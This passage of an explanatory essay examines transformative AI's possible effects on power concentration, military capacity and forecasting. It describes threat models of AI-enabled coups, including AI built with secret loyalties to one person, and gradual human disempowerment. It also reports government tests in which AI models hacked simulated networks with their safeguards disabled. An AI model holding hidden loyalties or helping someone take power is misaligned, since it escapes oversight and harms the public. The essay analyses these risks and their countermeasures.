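Replacing an army with AI requires capable robots and a way to keep them supplied. If people still repair the robots and run the power stations, they can refuse to help, although a fast coup might succeed before they organised. Building secret loyalty into AI requires less open support but depends on nobody discovering it. Exclusive access to AI could matter earliest, because AI can hack and plan without robots.

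Davidson and his co-authors propose countermeasures for each. AI companies should make their systems refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts should check those systems for hidden loyalties. Several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems. Governments should buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier, so that a single corrupted model cannot control everything. Such rules are easier to introduce while a ruler still needs other people's cooperation, because a ruler who already commands loyal AI has little reason to accept them.

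### Losing influence without a coup

People can lose power without anyone planning a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human participation. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but people also have influence because institutions need their work. A government that depends on healthy, educated taxpayers has a reason to provide hospitals and schools even when no election is near.

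As AI replaces human work, that reason weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them, and a ministry may face similar pressure to save money. Each replacement can be sensible by itself. But companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics, governments that depend on those companies can favour them, and AI-made culture can help persuade people to accept the result. Kulveit and his co-authors think this process could leave humanity permanently without power, even if no AI system tries to take it.

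The change might begin with taxes. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue in 2024, and most of that came from people's work. In Restrepo's model, pay shrinks to almost nothing as a share of income, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that a government could then no longer rely on taxing it. A government that depended on taxes from a handful of AI companies would have to listen to those companies and would have less financial reason to listen to everyone else.

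States that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. Even the richest oil states need soldiers and officials, so none of these cases shows what happens when a government can do without people entirely.

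Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, whose 2025 work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, give another reason power might become more centralised. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never match a market, because much useful knowledge is local. A shop manager knows which customers will wait for a late delivery, and a driver knows which road floods. In a market, each can act on that knowledge without explaining it to a planner.

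Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could make such knowledge "alienable", meaning that a company or government could separate it from the person who has it. AI might learn what the manager knows from messages and sales records, combine it with knowledge from every other shop, and work out what each shop should do. Making decisions centrally could then be more efficient than leaving them to local managers. The manager would also lose the bargaining power that came from knowing something headquarters didn't.

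Efficient planning would not necessarily mean dictatorship, since an elected parliament could use the same tools. People might also stop sharing what they know if they expected others to use it against them. But whoever controlled the central system would gain a great deal of power, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn.

### What could keep power spread out

Rival centres of power can stop any one person from taking control. As long as several companies and public bodies have AI of similar quality, nobody has exclusive access, and each can use its own systems to look for a hidden plot. This is a good safeguard against the risk that Davidson and his co-authors describe, and their proposals rely on it. It is a much weaker safeguard against the risk that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, because competition pushes each company to replace people before its rivals do. A world with twenty rival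 AI companies might be safe from a coup and still leave ordinary people with little influence.

The number of future rivals is also uncertain, and two chapters in the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues disagree about it. Athey and Morton argue that high fixed costs and advantages in data tend to concentrate the AI industry. Chatterji, Rock and Talamás expect large companies to lose one of their old advantages, because any start-up will be able to hire the equivalent of a genius. They think the advantage will shift to data, relationships and physical assets, which established companies may already have.

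AI could also strengthen citizens and courts. It could help a tenant without a lawyer challenge an eviction, help a journalist search thousands of pages of government contracts, and help judges clear old cases. How much this protects people depends on who controls the AI, because officials could use it to spread lies that it could otherwise help citizens expose. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet warn in the same volume that if AI passes on reporting so efficiently that reporters can no longer earn a living from it, fewer people will gather the news that voters need to hold a government to account.

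The Industrial Revolution does not show which side would win, because some industrial societies became democracies and others became dictatorships. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), Barrington Moore traced one path to democracy in Britain, France and the United States, another to fascism in Germany and Japan, and a third to communism in Russia and China. He explained the differences mainly by the relations between landowners, peasants and the urban middle class, rather than by technology.

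Moore's dictatorships also show that rulers can depend on people without giving them freedom. Stalin needed millions of workers and soldiers, and controlled them through terror and propaganda. Strikes and mass armies helped workers gain power in some countries, but elsewhere rulers broke the unions while keeping their mass armies. The need for human cooperation is therefore better understood as a limit on rulers, even those like Stalin, than as a guarantee of democracy.

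### Why growth figures would miss it

GDP measures what an economy produces, not who holds political power. If a president replaced every judge with an AI that always ruled in the president's favour, economic statistics would show at most a fall in the cost of running the courts. Germany's output grew rapidly between 1933 and 1938, as the country recovered from the Depression and rearmed, while the Nazis destroyed its democracy.

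AI could pose political risks whether economic growth is slow or fast. Kokotajlo argued that gaining power might take only one very capable system, so it could happen even while growth is slow. Replacing workers with AI could push growth past Cotra's threshold, but according to Kulveit and his co-authors, it would also weaken people's hold on their governments.

Muehlhauser's measure of political freedom, the share of people who live in democracies, would show a successful coup in a large country. It could miss gradual disempowerment, because elections might continue for decades after they had stopped having much effect on decisions. More useful signs would include the share of government revenue that comes from people's work, the number of organisations that independently control leading AI systems, and how many people would have to cooperate for an illegal order to succeed. Anyone can estimate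 the revenue share from figures that governments publish, but governments have no regular statistics on how many people an illegal order would need.

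## War-making capacity

Muehlhauser includes military power among his measures of human progress because he found no better long-run guide to technology than Ian Morris's score for war-making capacity. Patent records don't go back far enough, but many early societies recorded their wars and buried warriors with their weapons. Scientific knowledge is also a poor guide to what a society can do. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, did little to expand what people could do until engineers used them to build things. War tests military strength in practice, because the stronger side tends to win.

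Over the last two centuries, much of the technology that made weapons deadlier also made people richer. AI might weaken that link, since a system that could win a war might be useless for curing a disease or running a factory.

### How Morris scores an army

Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, starts from the number of fighters a society can field. He adjusts this number for the range and force of their weapons and for their speed, defences and supplies, and tries to allow for morale, leadership and the wider economy. He gives the West 250 points for the year 2000, then works backwards, judging how much stronger the leading forces became in each period.

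| Year | West | East | Ratio of West to East |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 1500 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 1700 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 1800 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| 1900 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2000 | 250 | 12.5 | 20 |

The scores cover only the leading part of each region. The eastern score is therefore Japan's in 1900 and China's in 2000, and the western score in 2000 is that of the United States.

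Morris calls his fiftyfold rise for the West in the twentieth century "no more than a guesstimate". He thinks a hundredfold rise is just as plausible, and in one passage of the same work he gives twentyfold. The nineteenth-century rise could be twentyfold instead of tenfold. With the higher figures, western capacity rose almost 2,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, compared with 500-fold in the table. Either increase is far larger than the fourfold rise between 1500 and 1800, which historians call the European military revolution.

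The gap between East and West is less certain. Scores by the war-game designer James Dunnigan imply a ratio of only about 3 or 5 to 1 around 2000, depending on how one combines land and sea forces. If he is right, the gap was no wider than the one Morris estimates for 1900.

### What industry did to war

In 1800 a well-trained infantryman fired about four shots a minute, and his musket was nearly useless against a single target more than 75 metres away. By 1900 a British soldier's rifle could fire 20 to 30 rounds a minute and was accurate to about 500 metres. At sea, steam-powered steel battleships had replaced wooden sailing ships, and their guns reached about ten times as far.

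Factories supplied these weapons in large numbers. From the 1850s the British government's armoury at Enfield used American machine tools to make rifles with interchangeable parts. Previously, craftsmen had fitted each rifle's parts together by hand. Railways carried soldiers to war faster than they could march. In 1870 Prussia and its allies sent more than 400,000 men to the French frontier in under three weeks.

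Societies without such industry fell far behind. A British officer who fought in China in the 1840s thought the Chinese forces looked like pictures from a fourteenth-century chronicle. If western capacity grew steadily from 0.5 to 5 points over the century, it was already about ten times China's in the 1840s. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army supplied by a new desert railway killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50 of its own. The historian Daniel Headrick estimated that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. He attributed this expansion partly to steamboats and to quinine, which protected Europeans from malaria.

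War preparations may have helped to cause industrialisation as well as benefiting from it. The historian Priya Satia argues that Britain's demand for guns and other military supplies did more to drive the Industrial Revolution than scholars had recognised, according to Stanford News' *Great Britain’s need for guns, war supplies drove 18th-century industrialism*. Her research began with Samuel Galton, a Quaker gunmaker in Birmingham. In 1795 his congregation told him to give up the trade or leave, and he replied that every industrial job in the town contributed to war in some way. Most scholars put more weight on textiles, steam and iron. But if Satia is even partly right that military demand sped up industrialisation, rivalry between governments could speed up AI in the same way.

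### How AI could add to military power

By Morris's figures, the largest army roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from 1.16 million soldiers in 1900 to about 2.25 million in 2000, while western war-making capacity rose fiftyfold. Most of that rise therefore came from each soldier becoming more capable. Autonomous weapons could also increase the number of fighters, because a state could build them as fast as its factories allowed.

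A remotely piloted drone needs a trained pilot and a radio link, which an enemy can jam. By 2025 both sides in the war in Ukraine were using some drones that could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, though a person usually still chose the target. If drones could also find and choose targets, one operator might launch thousands. An army would still need explosives, batteries and a way to bring the drones within range.

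AI could break into the networks an enemy uses to command troops, move fuel and supply electricity. It could also speed up weapons research, although engineers would still have to build and test a new missile before an army could rely on it.

A larger economy could matter as much as any new weapon. Suppose two equally rich states spend the same share of their income on defence. If AI raises one state's growth to 15% a year while the other's stays at 3%, the first can spend three times as much as the second after ten years. With growth of 30%, it can spend ten times as much.

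### One decisive weapon or many small improvements

The United States built the atomic bomb, a uniquely powerful weapon, within a few years and without first transforming its economy. Some people expect AI to work similarly. It might disable an enemy's command system in one attack, or find all of the enemy's nuclear missile submarines. Such an advantage could appear suddenly and belong to one state alone.

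The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think electricity is a better model. In *Engines of power* (2021), they argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces through many separate uses and through a more productive economy, and only after a long delay. Electricity gave armies searchlights, telegraphs, radio and more accurate guns. Each improvement was limited, but together they transformed war. The armed forces caused part of the delay. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, because senior officers saw that it would let people on land give them orders at sea.

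Ding and Dafoe also argue that such technologies favour countries with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia's armed forces promoted electricity energetically before the First World War, but the country had few electrical engineers and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men. Russia's general backwardness does not fully explain this weakness, because its submarines, which took a smaller group of specialists to build well, came much closer to matching Britain's.

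If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe expect communications, intelligence and logistics to matter more than autonomous weapons, and a large supply of ordinary AI engineers to matter more than a few brilliant researchers.

The forecasters rely on one historical case and acknowledge that countries may now adopt new technology faster. AI also differs from electricity because it can do some of the engineers' work. Electricity could not make up for Russia's lack of electricians, but a country short of programmers might use AI to write its software.

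### Hacking in 2026

Cyber operations provide some of the best public evidence of how fast AI's military uses are improving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to break into them. According to AISI, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

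By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attacks. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

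Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

Real attacks have been less sophisticated. In September, officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the new abilities (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap AI models that anyone could download.

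These results show that one military use of AI has developed long before the 2050s, but they do not settle which model of military change is right, because Ding and Dafoe's theory allows for early successes of this kind. Russia, for example, pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, ten years before poor communications helped to destroy its army at Tannenberg.

### More power than a rival

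Power can shift greatly between states without any rise in their total capacity. Suppose two states have 100 points each, and one uses AI to disable four fifths of the other's forces. The first state is now five times as strong as the second, which is Morris's ratio between West and East in 1900. But its score is still 100, and the two states' combined capacity has fallen from 200 points to 120.

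Neglect can reduce a society's war-making capacity. By Morris's estimates, Chinese capacity fell by about a fifth during the eighteenth century, while Europe's rose by more than 40%. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both built far more destructive forces during the Cold War, but neither gained enough of an advantage to attack the other safely.

A rise in total war-making capacity is a poor test of whether AI has changed the balance of power, because a state might gain control over its neighbours with forces that would look unremarkable on a chart of war-making capacity over two centuries.

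### What could blunt an advantage

Defenders can use AI too. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand security flaws in its core in October 2026 alone. But it also reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. A hospital, for example, cannot let an AI experiment on machines that keep patients alive, while an attacker may not care if those machines fail.

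Nuclear weapons also limit what a stronger state can do. A country that is losing a conventional war can threaten nuclear retaliation, and even a few surviving warheads might deter an invader. This protection would weaken if AI could find the missiles or disable the systems that launch them. Cyber weapons are harder to use as a deterrent. A government can test a nuclear bomb to show that it works, but if it reveals how it would break into a rival's network, the rival can fix the flaw.

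Rivals can also catch up by imitation. Japan's navy grew from one fortieth of Britain's tonnage in 1880 to almost a fifth in 1900, and Japan defeated Russia in 1905. Countries can sometimes import weapons they cannot make. Ethiopia's army used imported rifles and artillery to defeat Italy's at Adwa in 1896.

AI software can spread much faster than battleships. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the leading private ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But even a short delay matters when AI is improving quickly. Reports that AI had beaten the institute's hardest network came only eight months after AI's first success against its small, weakly defended one.

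Defeating an army is also easier than governing the country afterward. The United States quickly defeated Iraq's army in 2003, then struggled for years against poorly equipped insurgents. AI that could watch and police a population might make occupation easier, just as it might help a ruler control people at home.

### Why a short lead could still be disastrous

A state that expects to lose its advantage within months has a reason to use it quickly. Its rival has a reason to strike first, or to let commanders or machines fire without waiting for orders. These actions could start a nuclear war, which might do most of its damage in a day. One type of Soviet missile from the 1960s could carry a warhead with more than 30 times the explosive power of all the bombs the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in three years.

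Expecting a rival to gain a military advantage might be enough to cause a war, even if the rival never gains it. In 1914 some German leaders favoured war soon because they expected Russia's army to become too strong by about 1917. Russia collapsed into revolution that year, but by then millions of people had died in the war.

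## Why specific outcomes are hard to forecast

Faster growth, mass unemployment, political upheaval and a leap in military power could occur in almost any combination, and decades apart. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by a certain year therefore doesn't specify which of them will follow, and it is often unclear what is supposed to have happened by that year.

### Four possible dates

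In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He had little published evidence. In the survey he found most useful, the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, but Karnofsky suspected the experts had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with a few technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic.

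Half of those twenty years have passed, and it is still not obvious what would make the estimate right. In one footnote to his 2019 note, Muehlhauser describes it as the chance that somebody will have "developed" transformative AI by 2036. In another, he says there is a decent chance that within a few decades AI will have more or less locked in a change that large, even if most of the change comes later. He compares this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed, although most of the world had yet to feel them.

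That makes at least four dates that a forecaster could have in mind:

| Date | In the Industrial Revolution | A forecast about AI that uses this date |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the technology | 1776, when James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work | Karnofsky's jobs test, which requires only ability |
| People use it widely | After about 1830, when steam began to raise British productivity noticeably | Scenarios for unemployment in 2030 |
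| Its main effects become unavoidable | Perhaps 1810 | Muehlhauser's second footnote |
| Most of its effects have happened | The twentieth century, for most of the world | Davidson's question about explosive growth by 2100 |

If Muehlhauser is right about 1810, the effects became unavoidable about twenty years before steam mattered much to the British economy. The date they became unavoidable is the most important one for anyone who hopes to change the outcome, but nobody could have observed it at the time, and historians cannot prove it now.

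Suppose two people agree that a laboratory will build the decisive system in 2032, that firms will use it widely by 2040, and that the world will look transformed by 2055. If one reports the first date and the other the last, they will seem to disagree by 23 years.

### How the estimates moved

Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy forecast another date, the year when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. She estimated how much computation the training would take, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the computation available to developers was growing. Her median estimate for that year was around 2050.

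In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her first reason was that she had changed what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI that automated most machine learning research would be enough, because it would quickly lead to AI with the other abilities. If human developers would need ten years to get from there to an AI scientist, automation that made their work ten times faster would cut that to one year.

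Cotra shifted her forecast by ten years partly because AI had progressed faster on some benchmarks than forecasters had expected, and partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI. She called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise", and admitted to a bias towards small revisions, because a large one would make her earlier views look unreasonable.

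Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges the 2020 forecast about twenty years too late, and traces most of the error to a single input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was nearer 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that the useful computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The time needed to make up a shortfall is:

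years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The shortfall is roughly a trillionfold, which takes 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. A 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson gives a date of 2030 with the corrected inputs.

The predicted event has not happened, so "twenty years too late" is a judgment based on other people's current forecasts. The article also treats the prediction as one about AGI, whereas Cotra defined transformative AI by its potential effect on economic growth. Better figures for computing cannot show whether a model trained in 2030 could make the world economy grow by 20% a year.

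Karnofsky published new estimates in 2021 in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post about how much proof such claims need. He put the chance of transformative AI, a term he was by then using more loosely to mean something like PASTA, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He compared these estimates with those in an Open Philanthropy report that deliberately ignored almost everything about how AI works. The report based its estimates only on how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and their lack of success so far. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

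The report's method extends an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. A simple version, with one attempt a year since 1956, gives about an 18% chance of success between 2021 and 2036. But it also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, so the report used more cautious versions. Karnofsky argued that his own figure for 2036 did not need extraordinary evidence, because someone who knew nothing about recent progress should already arrive at most of that probability. His figures for 2060 and 2100 were more than three times the report's, so they depended much more on the details of AI.

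### What recent forecasts are about

Most forecasts made in 2026 concern narrower milestones, and their wording matters more as the dates get closer. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She distinguishes three points at which people might say that AI has taken over a field:

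- Adequacy: AI could just about keep the field going if every human left.
- Parity: losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the humans.
- Supremacy: the work would go faster without the humans, who only get in the way, as they now do in chess.

No major industry has reached even adequacy. In farming, for example, the world's tractors would stand idle without people. For research on AI itself, Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Even within this one forecast, "AI will take over AI research" could refer to dates about three years apart, depending on which milestone is meant.

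AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", a milestone close to parity in programming. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where SWE means software engineering, raises the estimated chance of a harder milestone, the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, and calls this guess unstable.

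The forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, has a long-running question about the first general AI system. To count, a system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model car from instructions. A system could meet all these criteria and still be too expensive for anyone to use.

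None of these milestones includes a change in growth, employment, government or war. They are useful for predicting such changes if one thinks that automated AI research will lead to them. Someone who doubts this would learn mostly about programming from an early date for the Automated Coder.

These forecasts also change quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he set out to explain why experts' timelines had become longer, but opinion reversed as he finished his research. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would take another decade to work properly, but two months later he was calling them a powerful alien tool.

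Wiblin also explains why strong test results may not carry over to jobs. The testing organisation METR measures the length of task that AI can complete half the time. By its rule of thumb, AI always succeeds at about a third of tasks of that length, sometimes at another third and never at the rest. Repeated attempts help with the middle group, but a firm that replaced its staff with AI would have nobody to do the last group. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and quick feedback. Wiblin considers the gap between these tasks and messy ones, like running a shop, one of the largest open questions in forecasting AGI.

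### The same probability, different futures

Two people can agree on how likely transformative AI is and still expect very different things from it. Suppose AI could transform society either mainly by speeding up research, while most people keep their jobs, or mainly by replacing workers. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the chance of mass unemployment is 10% in the first case, 70% in the second, and zero without transformative AI.

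| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the research path | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of the replacement path | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of transformative AI | 60% | 60% |
| Mass unemployment by the research path | 50% × 10% = 5% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Mass unemployment by the replacement path | 10% × 70% = 7% | 50% × 70% = 35% |
| Chance of mass unemployment | 12% | 36% |

Anna and Ben would give the same answer in a survey that asked only about transformative AI, but Ben has three times as much reason to prepare for mass unemployment. A third person, Carla, might give transformative AI only a 40% chance but expect it to come entirely by replacing workers. She would put the chance of mass unemployment at 28%, more than twice Anna's estimate, even though she thinks transformative AI is less likely than Anna and Ben do.

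If Anna and Ben learned that transformative AI had arrived, they would still disagree about the chance of mass unemployment. Her estimate would rise to 20% and his to 60%, so his would remain three times hers. To agree, they would have to learn which path AI was taking.

The 70% is as disputable as the other numbers. If Ben came to believe that pay would fall quickly enough for most displaced workers to find other jobs, he might lower it to 20%. His estimate of the chance of mass unemployment would then drop from 36% to 11%, below Anna's, though his view of AI hadn't changed. He would expect falling pay instead, which could be just as bad for the workers.

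People's reactions are even harder to quantify. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update objected that it gave little attention to regulation. Cars and computers spread with few restrictions at first, but governments tightly controlled nuclear power and human cloning. The reader argued that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, forecasts that assumed no such delay would have left out one of the most important influences on when it arrived. Reactions can also change AI's effects. If a forecast of mass unemployment were widely believed, a government might tax automation or subsidise jobs, and so prevent the unemployment.

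### The record so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

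| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
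| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Nothing large (most forecasters) | Nothing large |

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of the seven. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

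The last row of the table matters most for transformative AI. It shows that forecasters were badly wrong about AI's abilities but right about its effect on the economy. The revenue figures help explain this, since $100 billion is only about 0.1% of gross world product. But they may also have been right by luck. If they underestimated AI's abilities and overestimated how quickly abilities turn into output, the two errors would have cancelled out.

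The easiest economic forecast to get right is that things will carry on as usual, but it fails when a large change begins. Someone who predicted no large effect every year from 1700 would have been right for more than a century. Eighteen months without a large effect on GDP are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could predict when one would begin.

Other reviews found that some forecasts were accurate and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The exception was a hacking test called Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cotra, scoring her own 2025 predictions on Planned Obsolescence, found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. But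 she had underestimated AI companies' yearly revenue rate, which reached $30.5 billion when she had predicted about $17 billion. Lowering all her forecasts to correct for a general habit of overestimating AI would have made the revenue forecast even worse.

Most people also seem too sure of their forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, examined predictions for 2027 that people gave as ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. If people are this overconfident about a test score two years away, their ranges for unemployment in 2040 deserve even less trust.

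### Disagreement about words and about the world

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth in a table. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to growth of 18% a year in work by Korinek and Suh. The lowest and highest forecasts are answers to different questions. Acemoglu asked what AI tools like those of the early 2020s would add over ten years. Korinek and Suh asked what would happen if machines learned to do everything people can. Both could be right if such machines don't arrive within Acemoglu's decade.

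Some of the gap between forecasts remains even when economists ask the same question. Aghion and Bunel, for example, answered Acemoglu's question with a much higher estimate than his. But most of the gap between their estimates and the 18% figure comes from assuming a different kind of AI. Whether and when that kind of AI will exist is a separate dispute, which comparing growth rates cannot settle.

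Averaging the forecasts does not help either. Suppose someone gives the Korinek and Suh scenario a 10% chance and Acemoglu's a 90% chance, and growth without AI would be 2% a year. On average, AI then adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth. That would be a boom comparable to past ones, but this person does not expect it, because it matches neither scenario.

Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Each had spent hundreds of hours on such questions. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Since the question was worded the same for all three, the tenfold difference came from their views of the world.

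In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI and machinery could maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Lee's main reason is that physical things take longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks today's humanoid robots lack sensitive hands and would break down too often. He also doubts that AI could easily pick up the unwritten knowledge of the people who run chip factories. He suggests that if all those people vanished, the rest of humanity might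 need decades to restart production from the textbooks.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, and that better AI would fix this. She expects companies to train AI on factory work because automating it would be profitable, and expects future systems to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Evidence such as a robot working for a year without repairs could narrow these disagreements.

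The definition matters even here. Lee thinks an AI directing people through cameras and earpieces could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace those people. For someone worried about political power, that less demanding milestone might be the important one.

### Whether to forecast the broad category at all

"Transformative AI" covers very different futures. The main reason to use the term, rather than forecast each effect separately, is that a broad category includes possibilities nobody has listed. Karnofsky chose a broad category partly for this reason, since his estimate for the next twenty years depended on there being many ways for AI to become transformative.

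A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there are three ways for AI to transform society, each with a 4% chance and each independent of the others. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.04)³ = 11.5%

Someone could therefore expect each particular story to be wrong and still think the total chance was above 10%. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from the dispute about Cotra's 2020 forecast. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected earlier dates than hers because he thought either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find new ones. By 2026 no new method had transformed the field, but the existing ones had improved so fast that his broader prediction of earlier dates still looked right.

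AI's total impact is also what a funder needs to estimate when deciding whether to work on AI at all. Open Philanthropy was comparing AI with causes such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, and it could do that without knowing whether AI would transform the world through science, work or weapons.

The calculation works only if the possibilities are independent. If all three depend on the same uncertain breakthrough, and that breakthrough would bring all of them, the total chance is still 4%. A long list of ways AI might change the world could also raise a person's estimate of the chance that it will, without giving them any new evidence. In the 1990s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people judge a category more likely when someone spells out its parts.

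Once a funder has chosen AI, the broad category is much less useful for deciding how to spend the money. Anna and Ben agree on the 60%, but Anna would spend most of her money preparing for a flood of new technologies, while Ben would spend most of his helping displaced workers.

One alternative is to write scenarios. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, describes a very rapid rise of AI month by month. According to Todd, events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario put the leading AI company's earnings at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Scenarios make people think through how one event would lead to another, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. A scenario with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance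 of being right about all of them.

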